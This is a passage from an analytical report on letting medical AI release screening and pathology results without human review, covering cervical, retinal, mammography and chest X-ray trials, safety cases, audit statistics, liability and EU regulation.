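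The ranking was clearly useful. Eight of the ten misses were outside the routine samples, which supports the FDA's decision to keep high-risk slides away from AutoPap. But with only two misses in 222, the true share could be about 3%.

The trial also could not count disease that both readings missed. Of the 4,569 women whose slides the machine set aside, 4,452 were not referred, so nobody examined them further. The 3.1% is therefore a share of only the disease that the trial found.

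Four of the ten misses were severe changes or cancers. A rapid review, in which a person looks quickly at each set-aside slide, would have caught none of these four. A brief human check may reassure a laboratory without making the set-aside group much safer.

Automation did less well in the rest of the trial. For the slides it did not set aside, the machine chose a limited number of fields for a person to look at. This assisted reading found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ than manual reading. Reviewers re-examined 61 cases that assisted reading had missed and concluded that in 46 of them the machine had displayed the abnormal cells but the person had not recognised them. Kitchener and colleagues advised against assisted reading but judged "no further review" to be very reliable. The step involving a human was the weakest part of the system, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the set-aside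 slides were the easiest ones.

### Scotland's retinal photographs

Scotland went further and put such a system into routine use. Before that, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010), in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, ran the software on photographs of 33,535 patients whom human graders in Glasgow and Fife had already graded. The software checks whether the photographs are clear enough and looks for microaneurysms and small dot-shaped haemorrhages. A patient needs no human grading if the photographs are clear and the software finds neither, as was the case for 12,185 patients (36.3%).

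The human graders had wanted closer follow-up for 127 of those patients. Seven senior ophthalmologists reviewed the disputed cases:

| Ophthalmologists' view | Patients |
|---|---|
| The software was right, and the patient could wait 12 months | 63 |
| The software was wrong | 37 |
| No consensus | 27 |

Fleming and colleagues give the error rate as 0.11%, or 37 of all 33,535 patients. The selective risk is more relevant to the fourth premise. It is 0.30%, or 37 of the 12,185 patients whom the software cleared, and it rises to 0.53% if the software was also wrong about all 27 patients on whom the ophthalmologists could not agree. All seven ophthalmologists gave the same grade in only 20 of the 127 disputed cases, so the reference standard was weak for these cases.

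The software caught all 697 patients with the more serious grades of retinopathy. Of its 37 errors, 31 were in patients with referable maculopathy, which is disease near the centre of the retina. Fleming and colleagues suggest that these eyes had fatty deposits but no obvious microaneurysms, and the software did not check for fatty deposits. They also argue that the harm would mostly have been limited, because only 13.2% of patients with signs of referable maculopathy in another Scottish study received laser treatment, and patients come back for another photograph.

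In the new clinics, 36.3% of patients would have needed no human grading, compared with 45.7% in an earlier study in Grampian. The likely reason is that dirt or faulty sensors in eight of the ten cameras left specks that look like microaneurysms. As a result, more healthy patients were sent to human graders, which is a fairly safe error because it takes up graders' time but doesn't cause disease to be missed.

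In their audit, Fleming and colleagues did not look for disease that the human graders had missed, so nobody knows whether the software's 37 errors are more or fewer than a human grader would have made on the same patients.

WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* dates the start of routine use to 2012 and reports that about 40% of patients now get no human grading. It is still unclear whether this arrangement is as good as human grading. A review for the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) cites *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the Scottish software is less sensitive than human graders to any retinopathy. Most of that difference may be harmless. In the 2010 audit, the software also missed 16% of patients with mild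 disease, but these patients had the same 12-month follow-up as patients with no disease.

The same review found no recent study from the UK or similar countries that measured whether automated grading affects patients' sight. The other UK nations still use human graders for every patient. The committee's standing advice was against automated grading when it opened a consultation on the new evidence in May 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*). The consultation closed in August. Under the proposal for England, a human grader would read the photographs of a random 10% of the patients cleared by software. England already rechecks 10% of the photographs that its first human graders call normal, so the other 90% would go from one human reading to none.

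### The AITIC trial

The strongest prospective evidence comes from breast screening. CoDoC's mammogram results came from past readings, but the AITIC trial, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested AI-based triage within a working screening programme in Córdoba, Spain. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial in detail.

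The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71. About 17,300 had an ordinary digital mammogram and about 14,000 had tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal, and no human read them. Two radiologists read each of the others with the software's help.

In this paired design, every woman's images went through both strategies. Two radiologists also read each examination in the usual way, without AI, including those the software had cleared.

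| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | about 1,500 (4.8%) | about 1,720 (5.5%) |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the AI strategy found 30 more cancers. But the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, rose by 14.8% in relative terms. That is about 220 more women, roughly 190 of whom did not have cancer.

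The trial tested these results for noninferiority, which means that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Because any trial result is uncertain, the whole confidence interval has to stay within the margin, not just the central estimate. AITIC's margin was 5% in relative terms. Double reading recalled about 1,500 women, so the margin was about 75 extra recalls. The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women than double reading, so it failed the test for recall. For cancer detection, it was both noninferior and superior.

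Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the correct recall rates but wrongly says that they achieved noninferiority.

The rise in recalls may partly reflect local rules. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the same programme, explains that a woman in Córdoba is recalled if either radiologist wants it, without discussion between them. A false mark from the software can therefore cause a recall by persuading just one radiologist. A programme that settles disagreements before recalling anyone might see a smaller increase.

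### Eleven cancers in the unread group

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI strategy alone found 54, and double reading alone found 24. Eleven of those 24 were in women whom the software had rated as low-risk, so no radiologist in the AI strategy saw their images. Radiologists in the AI strategy read the images of the other 13 women but did not recall them.

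The 19,917 unread examinations included 11 cancers, or about one in 1,800. If the software had chosen the same number of examinations at random, they would have included about 126 of the 198 cancers found by double reading. So the selection worked well, and most of the 11 cancers were subtle. They still matter to the women concerned, who would have waited about two years for their next screening.

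Nine of the 11 known misses were in tomosynthesis examinations. The software set aside a similar share of both kinds of examination, but the rate of known misses was about one in 1,000 for tomosynthesis and one in 5,400 for ordinary mammograms. The same score of 7 may therefore carry a different risk depending on the equipment. Or tomosynthesis may have let the human readers see cancers that would have been invisible on an ordinary mammogram. In that case, the software may have missed just as many cancers on ordinary mammograms, since the 11 include only those the comparison readers caught.

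Cancers that both strategies missed would appear later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled examination. The study could not compare the two strategies on this outcome because each woman received both. If double reading found a cancer that the AI strategy had missed, she got treatment and the cancer could not become an interval cancer. Following the 19,917 women could show how many cancers both strategies missed, but not which strategy would leave patients better off.

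The paired counts allow a rough estimate of how unread and read images each affected detection. Leaving images unread reduced the number of cancers found by 11. Among the images that radiologists read under both strategies, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed and missed 13 that double reading found, a net gain of 41. The overall gain was therefore 30 cancers, and all of the benefit came from images that radiologists read.

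A tougher comparison for the AI strategy than the one in the trial would be a programme in which radiologists use AI support and still read everything. That programme might find up to 11 more cancers than the AI strategy did, but it would need 39,834 extra readings, or about 3,600 for each additional cancer. In the group that radiologists did read, they found about one cancer per 100 readings. A programme with too few radiologists could reasonably decide that the extra readings would do more good elsewhere.

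Finding more cancers also does not always help patients. The AI strategy found 10% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some carcinomas in situ would never have caused harm. A trial therefore needs to measure patients' health after screening as well as the number of cancers detected.

### What MASAI adds

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening, followed them for two years, and measured interval cancers directly. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*.

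In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination. One radiologist read those with risk scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Reading work fell by 44%.

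| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below 1.20, the limit set by the trial's 20% noninferiority margin. AusDoc's headline that AI cut interval cancers by 12% overstates the result, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%. Gommers and colleagues claim only noninferiority for this outcome.

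The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the extra cancers found at screening, and only a small part from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Some of the 76 extra cancers will have been caught a few years early, to the patient's benefit, and others might never have needed treatment.

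MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most women, but it does not show that AI can replace the remaining radiologist. When a woman had a score of 2, a radiologist could still notice a cancer that the software had missed. Any cancer caught this way counted towards MASAI's results, but it would have gone undetected under AITIC's arrangement.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a large German study of AI in routine screening, found that radiologists spent less time on examinations that the software had tagged as normal. This is a sensible use of time if the software is right, but it also means that a single human reading of a low-risk image could become a glance, which would offer less protection than a careful reading.

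Testing whether leaving some images unread raises the interval cancer rate would take a large, expensive trial. AITIC's 11 missed cancers amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If all of them became interval cancers in a population like MASAI's, the rate would rise by 20%, from 1.76 to about 2.1 per 1,000. MASAI, with almost 106,000 women, could only just rule out an increase of that size. The extra cancers found with AI support might also offset the increase, so a trial that compared only total interval cancer rates could miss it.

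### Routing and marking

Both trials changed two things at once. The software routed examinations by deciding how many radiologists would read each one, and it marked suspicious areas on the images they read. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes both uses in MASAI, and in AITIC, radiologists had AI support for every examination they read.

When a trial combines marking and routing, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Suppose marking finds 40 more cancers and routing loses 10. The trial would show a gain of 30, and a hospital might conclude that routing helps, although marking alone would have found more cancers. A hospital that bought the routing software without the marks would find fewer cancers than before.

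A trial with four groups (ordinary reading, marking only, routing only, and both) would separate the effects of marking and routing. AITIC's paired counts are a partial substitute, but the net gain of 41 among the images that people read does not come only from the marks. Two separate pairs of radiologists would find slightly different cancers even without AI. The radiologists in the AI strategy also worked through a list of high-risk examinations, which may have made them quicker to suspect cancer. They recalled about 15% of the women whose images they read, compared with 4.8% under ordinary double reading.

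Retrospective studies can isolate the effect of routing more easily, since no images have to be reread. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. Routing by AI score could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. AITIC's software missed 5.6% of the cancers found by double reading when it set aside 64% of examinations. The two results are roughly consistent, given the small numbers, and neither includes any help from marks.

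### Chest X-rays

Trials on chest X-rays have been less careful but have involved far larger numbers. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that picks out normal images so that no radiologist needs to read them. The software cleared between 15% and 99.8% of images, with a weighted average of 42.3%. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8%.

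The average does not show what matters for safety. The table shows four of the studies, with the last column calculated from the counts in the review.

| Setting | Share of images cleared | Share of abnormal images caught | Abnormal images among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 9% | 99.1% | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 96.2% | 749 of 936,252 (0.08%) |
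| General population, India | 99.8% | 66.7% | 1,011 of 1,010,825 (0.10%) |
| General population, Moscow | 54.8% | 99.9% | 290 of 315,491 (0.09%) |

(The review lists 28% as the share cleared in Denmark, but its own counts show that this is the share of normal images cleared.)

The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal images, but its selective risk was only one in 1,000 because just 0.3% of the images were abnormal. The Danish software caught almost every abnormal image, yet one in 13 of the images it cleared was abnormal, because most of the patients had something wrong with them. A hospital would choose the Indian software if it looked only at selective risk and the Danish software if it looked only at sensitivity.

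The Danish result is still not a reason to prefer human reading, because the radiologists' original reports caught only 72.3% of the abnormal images in that study. The study also classed anything from a minor old scar to a tumour as abnormal, so we cannot tell from the counts how many of the misses would have harmed a patient.

Vasilev and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low because five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias, yet they conclude that the software is ready for clinical use. These two judgements are hard to reconcile. The Moscow study, the only large one under real working conditions, comes from the same research group and reports no false positives among more than 315,000 normal images. No reader, human or machine, is likely to be that accurate, so the figure probably reflects how the study classified the images that the software flagged.

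They also propose having two different AI systems examine every image and using the more cautious answer, which they expect to eliminate clinically significant errors. That is too optimistic, because two systems can fail on the same images, as the networks did in the liver-scan study by Kutlu and colleagues.

### The trial now under way in the UK

The next large trial, EDITH, will not test unread images either, because at least one radiologist will still read every image (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua). EDITH began recruiting in November 2026 in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites, and tests whether AI can replace one of the two people who now read each mammogram (The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection*).

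CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years. That is more than six times as many as in MASAI, so a comparison of interval cancers could be much more precise. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Such a shortage is also the main pressure to leave images unread, and programmes may face it before a trial has tested going from one reader to none.

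### What carries over to pathology scoring

MAVARIC is the closest precedent, since its slides came from a pathology laboratory, and its method would also work for HER2. If pathologists first score every slide, a laboratory can count the errors among the scores that the software would release before leaving any slide unread. AITIC's results by type of examination suggest counting those errors separately for each scanner and staining method, because the same threshold may carry different risks on each. High-risk slides were excluded from AutoPap, and HER2 scoring could have similar exclusions, for example for tumour types that were rare in the software's training data.

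The low error rates in screening do not carry over to HER2 scoring. In AITIC, only about eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that either strategy found, so software that cleared women at random would have been correct for about 99.2% of them. Transpara did much better than that, but HER2 software does not start from such a high baseline, and the software tested by Shen and colleagues was wrong on 15% of the scores it released.

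Some pathology tasks, such as reading prostate biopsies, are more like screening. These biopsies can be benign, and software could in principle clear the most clearly benign ones. But cancer is much more common in them than in routine mammograms, so software with a sensitivity good enough for breast screening would miss more cancers per 1,000 patients cleared.

Screening also differs from HER2 scoring because patients are routinely tested again. A woman whose cancer the software misses will have another mammogram in about two years, and a Scottish patient with diabetes returns for new photographs. These delays can do serious harm, but the repeat test gives another chance to find the disease. A HER2 score guides treatment soon after the laboratory reports it, and if the score is wrongly low, no routine step returns the slide to a pathologist.

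HER2 scoring also has no equivalent of the interval cancer. A cancer that appears a year after a normal mammogram prompts people to look again at the old images. If a patient's breast cancer returns after a wrong HER2 score, her doctors have no particular reason to suspect the score, because the relapse looks like those of patients who were scored correctly.

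## What must be shown before scores are released without review

A laboratory that releases a wrong HER2 score without review may never learn of the mistake, so it needs strong reasons to trust unreviewed scores before it starts releasing them. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

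### How a safety case is built

A safety case begins with a top claim about one use in one setting, such as "If this laboratory releases the software's scores under this rule, its patients will suffer no more harmful errors than if pathologists scored every slide." "The software is 95% accurate" is not an adequate top claim because it leaves out which patients the figure covers, how much harm the wrong scores cause, and what would happen without the software.

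Whoever writes the safety case then divides the top claim into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attaches evidence to each. The five premises of the case for selective automation could form the first layer. For example, the claim that a signal identifies incorrect scores would need a test on slides from the laboratory's own scanner.

The writer also lists the conditions under which the top claim no longer holds. If a laboratory tested its rule with one HER2 antibody and then buys another, it no longer has a safety case, even if nobody has noticed an error. The person who orders antibodies can learn from the list that the change affects the software.

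Reviewers of a safety case have to check both that the evidence is sound and that it supports the developer's claim. For example, every examination in the MASAI trial was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial does not support a claim that mammograms can be left unread.

### The York proposal

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide when medical software may act alone. The group, led from the University of York, calls this "autonomous decision support". Each case takes one of three routes: the software's answer is final, a clinician decides without the software, or a clinician decides after seeing the software's answer.

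One paper argues that earlier deferral systems relied too heavily on confidence. CoDoC, for example, accepts any confident answer, although a confident finding of cancer may still warrant a human reading. The paper proposes delegation criteria based on six factors and applies them to COBIx, a tool that examines biopsies of the colon and rectum.

| Factor | Question for the designers | Answer for COBIx |
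|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Which images, outputs and patients does the software cover? | Adult bowel biopsies with the routine H&E stain |
| Clinical context | Could the patient's history or other tests change the answer? | A pathologist reads the biopsy if a transplant complication is possible |
| Criticality | How much does each answer affect care? | A pathologist reads every biopsy that the software calls abnormal |
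| Confidence | Does higher confidence go with higher accuracy? | Only confident "normal" answers can go out unreviewed |
| Software's known failures | What does it get wrong within its scope? | A pathologist reads the biopsy if doctors suspect a disease that the tool tends to miss |
| Human failures | Where do clinicians often go wrong? | Not used, because too little is known |

COBIx first rejects unsuitable slides, such as those that are out of focus or contain tissue from elsewhere. It then outlines glands and cell nuclei and uses their features to sort the biopsy into "normal" or one of four abnormal categories. It classifies the whole slide as abnormal if even a small area contains suspected cancer.

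Even when COBIx confidently calls a biopsy normal, a pathologist reads the slide if the doctor who took the biopsy saw anything abnormal in the bowel through the endoscope. Suppose COBIx confidently calls 1,000 biopsies normal and is wrong about 10 of them. If the endoscopist saw something abnormal in 7 of those 10 patients and in 200 of the other 990, pathologists would read 207 biopsies and the software would release 793 scores, of which 3 would be wrong. The selective risk would fall from 1% to about 0.4%.

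Those numbers are invented, but they show the value of a check that doesn't depend on the slide. Such a check can catch errors that the software makes with complete confidence, but it cannot detect a disease that is invisible through the endoscope. Microscopic colitis, a cause of chronic diarrhoea, usually leaves the bowel looking normal, and doctors take biopsies from normal-looking bowel partly to find it. For patients with such a disease, safety would depend on COBIx alone.

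A pathologist reads the uncertain biopsies but can ask to see the software's prediction. In the liver-cancer experiment described earlier, wrong predictions misled pathologists most on the hardest slides, so it may be better to withhold the prediction until the pathologist has recorded an opinion.

Jia and colleagues expect faster results for patients and more time for complex cases, but they did not measure either. They report that large-bowel biopsies make up 10% of laboratory requests and that 30–40% of these are normal, so even releasing every normal one would remove only 3–4% of requests. They point out that normal biopsies are the quickest to read. Trainees would see fewer of them, which might distort their sense of what is normal and lead to overdiagnosis. Two of the authors co-founded Histofy, a pathology software company, and a third does some work for it.

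The proposal also raises several regulatory difficulties:

- The delegation criteria depend on how each hospital works, so the company and the hospital may have to finish designing them after the regulator has approved the device.
- Long-term safety requires following patients up, and checking that no demographic group does worse, without compromising their privacy.
- Hospitals need to measure how the arrangement affects clinicians' learning without turning the results into criticism of individuals.

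Jia and colleagues also write that no device has approval for autonomous use. That was already wrong in 2025, because IDx-DR had US authorisation.

### A safety case for HER2 software

A laboratory that wants to release some HER2 scores without review could start with 2+, the equivocal score, because a gene test follows it but does not follow 1+ or 3+. If the true score is 3+, the test will probably reveal the extra gene copies. If the true score is 1+ and the test is negative, the tumour counts as HER2-low either way. The main remaining danger is that the software scores a true 0 as 2+, because the patient might then receive trastuzumab deruxtecan without good reason.

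The top claim might then be that, for invasive breast cancers stained and scanned in this laboratory, releasing confident 2+ scores and immediately ordering the gene test causes no more harmful errors than having a pathologist score every slide.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects slides outside its scope | A test set with folds, poor stains, non-invasive tumour and rare tumour types | Laboratory data |
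| Very few of the released tumours are really 0 | Scores from several pathologists who have not seen the software's score | Laboratory data |
| The error rate is acceptable for each scanner and patient group | Separate counts for each | Laboratory data, then monitoring |
| Pathologists score the remaining slides at least as well as before | A comparison of pathologists working under both arrangements | Trial |
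| Patients get the right treatment at least as soon | Treatment decisions and waiting times under both arrangements | Trial |
| Errors stay rare | Audits and gene-test results | Monitoring |

A laboratory can answer most questions about the software with stored slides, because it can score them again as often as it likes. Claims about how pathologists will behave when their lists change can only be tested in a trial. The trial should assign whole weeks or whole laboratories to each arrangement, since assigning individual slides would give every pathologist a mixed list that represents neither.

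The laboratory could also look for an equivalent of the endoscopy check. One candidate is the model that predicts HER2 status from the ordinary H&E slide. If its prediction conflicted with the score from the HER2 slide, the case would go to a pathologist.

### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose the software releases *n* scores and experts find no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

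(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a laboratory therefore needs about 3,000 released cases without an error. Each error raises the number:

| Errors found | Cases needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The laboratory has to fix the size of the test in advance. If it keeps testing until it gets 3,000 correct scores in a row, it will eventually pass almost any software.

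Good software can also fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A developer who is confident in the product should plan a larger test that allows a few errors.

Few laboratories could collect 3,000 cases alone. A laboratory where the software would release 500 scores a year would need six years. Ten laboratories could contribute 300 cases each, but the result would describe the group. The bound for each laboratory would still be 3/300, or 1%, and a laboratory with a bad scanner could go unnoticed. Slides from the same staining batch can also go wrong together, in which case 3,000 slides provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

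A test set large enough to check the overall error rate can still include too few cancers to estimate precisely what share the software misses. If 6 in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, a sample of 3,000 includes only about 18 women with cancer. If the software wrongly clears none of the 18, the 95% upper bound on the share of cancers it misses is 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or 15%. Software that missed 15% of cancers would wrongly clear about 0.9 women per 1,000, so it would still meet an overall limit of 1 in 1,000.

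To show that the software misses no more than 1% of cancers, a programme would need to test it on about 300 cancers without a miss, which means screening roughly 50,000 women. Developers can save time by collecting images from 300 patients already known to have cancer. This can show what share of cancers the software misses, but they would still need to test it on a run of ordinary patients to learn how many healthy people it flags and how many cases it would release in practice.

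For HER2, the group to count would be tumours with extra gene copies. Suppose 15% of 3,000 tumours are truly 2+ and one in five of these has extra copies. That makes 90 patients. Even if the software scored none of them too low, its true rate of such errors in this group could still be about 3%. Finding these errors would also require gene tests on tumours that the software scores as 0 or 1+, which laboratories don't routinely test.

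### What a random audit can find

After release begins, a laboratory can have experts recheck a random sample, such as the 10% proposed for retinal screening in England. In the AITIC trial, the software cleared 19,917 examinations, and radiologists found cancer in 11 of them. A 10% audit would have covered about 2,000 of these examinations and found, on average, about one of the 11 cancers, with a 31% chance of finding none.

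Such an audit is also poor at detecting a change. Suppose the programme raises the alarm when an audit of this size finds two or more cancers. If the number of missed cancers doubled to 22, the alarm would go off about 66% of the time, but it would also go off about 30% of the time if nothing had changed. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every cancer, so real audits would do worse.

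An audit is much better at detecting high error rates than low ones. If 15% of released HER2 scores were wrong, as in the study by Shen and colleagues, a random sample of 20 would have a 96% chance of including at least one error.

A laboratory also has to decide how to respond when an audit finds an error. In a 10% audit, each error found suggests about nine more among the slides nobody checked. Laboratories keep their slides, so they can reread every slide whose score was released since the last clean audit. If the safety case already requires this, nobody has to argue for the extra work after an error is found.

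### Stopping rules and software updates

Vara, a Berlin company that sells breast-screening software, has built a stopping rule into its product. Its monitoring system, ATMON, tracks changes in mammography equipment, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall at each site. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every examination. The limits determine how much protection the rule provides, but Vara's announcement does not give them.

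Some signs of a problem appear quickly. If HER2 software normally releases 60 of every 100 slides, chance alone will rarely take the number below 45 or above 75. A week outside that range is a reason to stop the software and look for a cause, such as a new batch of stain. The gene test on each 2+ tumour also gives feedback within days or weeks. But cancers missed in screening may take two years to appear, so a rule based on them would stop the software long after the harm began.

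Going back to human reading also requires enough radiologists. A programme that had cut its staff to match the AI strategy's workload in AITIC would have to do 2.75 times as many readings. Unless it could borrow radiologists or delay screening, managers would be under pressure to keep the software running.

Evidence gathered on one version of the software may not fully apply to the next. Jia and colleagues recommend reviewing the delegation criteria whenever the software changes. A confidence of 0.9 may mean something different in the new version, so the old threshold could release different cases even if accuracy has improved.

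The laboratory can reuse earlier results by running both versions of the software on 3,000 stored slides that already have reference scores. If the versions differ on 90 slides, experts can concentrate on those, since the old results still apply to the other 2,910. However, the developer must not have used the same slides to improve the software, and slides from two years ago may not resemble the ones the laboratory produces now.

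Regulators face the same problem. Jia and colleagues cite draft FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes in advance what it may change after approval and how it will assess each change.

### When no expert is available

Deferral works only if an expert is available to take the case. If the only breast pathologist is on leave, the laboratory can hold the slide, send it elsewhere or release the software's score without review. The last option is the most tempting but also the least safe, because in the study by Shen and colleagues the software was right on only half of the cores that the rule deferred.

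For HER2 scoring, the best default is usually to hold the slide until an expert can review it, because a delay of a few days rarely changes the treatment. A brain scan that may show bleeding cannot wait, so its safety case would need to guarantee how quickly an expert will respond, perhaps by using a remote reader.

Where there is no pathologist, the realistic alternative to unreviewed scores may be no HER2 score and no HER2 drug, so software with a 10% error rate might do more good than harm. But a hospital would have to make that argument openly, with a different top claim. Evidence that deferral works in a well-staffed laboratory does not support it.

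### Who answers for an unreviewed error

When software only advises, the clinician who signs the report is usually held responsible for it. Jia and colleagues warn that clinicians can become "liability sinks", taking all the blame for harm that the software largely caused, even though they had no good way to judge its output. They argue that letting the software act alone on some cases could protect clinicians, because nobody would be pretending to check those cases. They add that clinicians whom a company employs to audit the released cases could become liability sinks too.

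It would be fairer to match responsibility to what each party can control. The developer can be responsible for how the software performs within its stated use, and the laboratory for keeping to that use and acting on the audits. Patients also need to know whom to approach when something goes wrong. A safety case can name these people, but it cannot determine how a court would divide the damages. Jia and colleagues call for more work on sharing liability across the health system.

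Some people believe that a named clinician must look at the image behind every result. *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reports that radiologists have resisted full automation of parts of their job for years. Self-interest may play a part, but there are good arguments for requiring a clinician. A clinician may know something about the patient that the image doesn't show, can explain the result, and can notice a failure that nobody thought to test for.

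The reply is that reviewing every score also harms patients. AITIC's figures suggest that a short-staffed programme might save more lives if its radiologists spent their time on the examinations that the software had not cleared. Delays also grow quickly. If a laboratory receives 100 slides a day but can read only 90, after 50 working days it has a backlog of 500 and patients wait more than five extra days. Releasing 10 slides a day without review would prevent this.

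A clinician's name on a report does not guarantee a careful reading. In experiments on automation bias, experts often accepted wrong automated suggestions. The stronger form of the view that a named clinician should answer for each score therefore requires an independent reading, which removes most of the time automation saves. The reply that automation frees time for clinicians works only if the hospital spends that time on patients.

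A hospital could also make a named clinician responsible for the release rule instead of for each result. Hospital laboratories already do something similar with routine blood tests, where computers release results that pass checks the laboratory director has approved. This seems a reasonable model for image scores, provided that the named clinician has the authority to stop the software and enough time to examine the audits. However, a blood analyser is easier to check because technicians can run samples of known concentration through it every day.

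### What regulators allow

Regulators have already allowed some results to go out without human review.

| Product | Decision | What may go unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPap | FDA, 1998 | Up to 25% of cervical smears |
| IDx-DR | FDA, 2018 | The referral result for every usable retinal photograph |
| ChestLink | EU clearance, 2022 | Normal chest X-rays |
| AIM-NASH | European Medicines Agency and FDA, 2025 | Nothing; a pathologist accepts or rejects each score |
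| Vara | EU certification, 2026 | Clearly normal screening mammograms |

In these three US decisions, the FDA judged each product for a particular use, so they are neither a general permission nor a general ban. The AIM-NASH decision, the only one about scoring biopsies, keeps a pathologist involved every time.

In Europe, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses higher-risk devices before they can carry the CE mark, which allows their sale. Vara's software already had approval as an independent second reader when it received certification in September 2026 to clear mammograms alone. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certification covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must read every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal. Vara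 has not named the notified body.

The main published evidence comes from a different use of the software. Vara cites PRAIM, the German study in which radiologists spent less time on examinations tagged as normal. PRAIM included 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. But it tested AI as support for double reading, and radiologists chose when to use the software. As The Next Web points out, it did not test leaving mammograms unread. AITIC did test this, but with another company's software. The notified body may have seen unpublished data, but a screening programme should ask how many cancers are among the examinations that Vara's software would clear.

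Certification also does not require anyone to use the product. Screening programmes follow national guidelines, and Vara does not expect them to adopt the new mode immediately.

The Swedish company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, which makes the chest X-ray software ChestLink. The description of a Sectra event in SIIM's *AI in Practice* presents the X-ray software as autonomous, but the pathology software, which other companies supply through Sectra's marketplace, as support for pathologists. This difference fits the evidence, since nobody has yet shown that any HER2 software can safely release scores without review.

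The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, also requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, as of 27 July 2026, they must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

None of this requires a person to review each result. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the same article does require two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The lawmakers could have required a check of every decision for medical devices too, but they did not. An automatic monitor like ATMON can help meet the duty, but a hospital would still need people who understand the software and have the power to stop it.

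Proving that human oversight works may be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to these requirements, partly because oversight depends on how aware the overseers are of their own tendency to rely on the system. For example, it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a stop button exists than to confirm that someone would press it in time.

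The duty will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law published in July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

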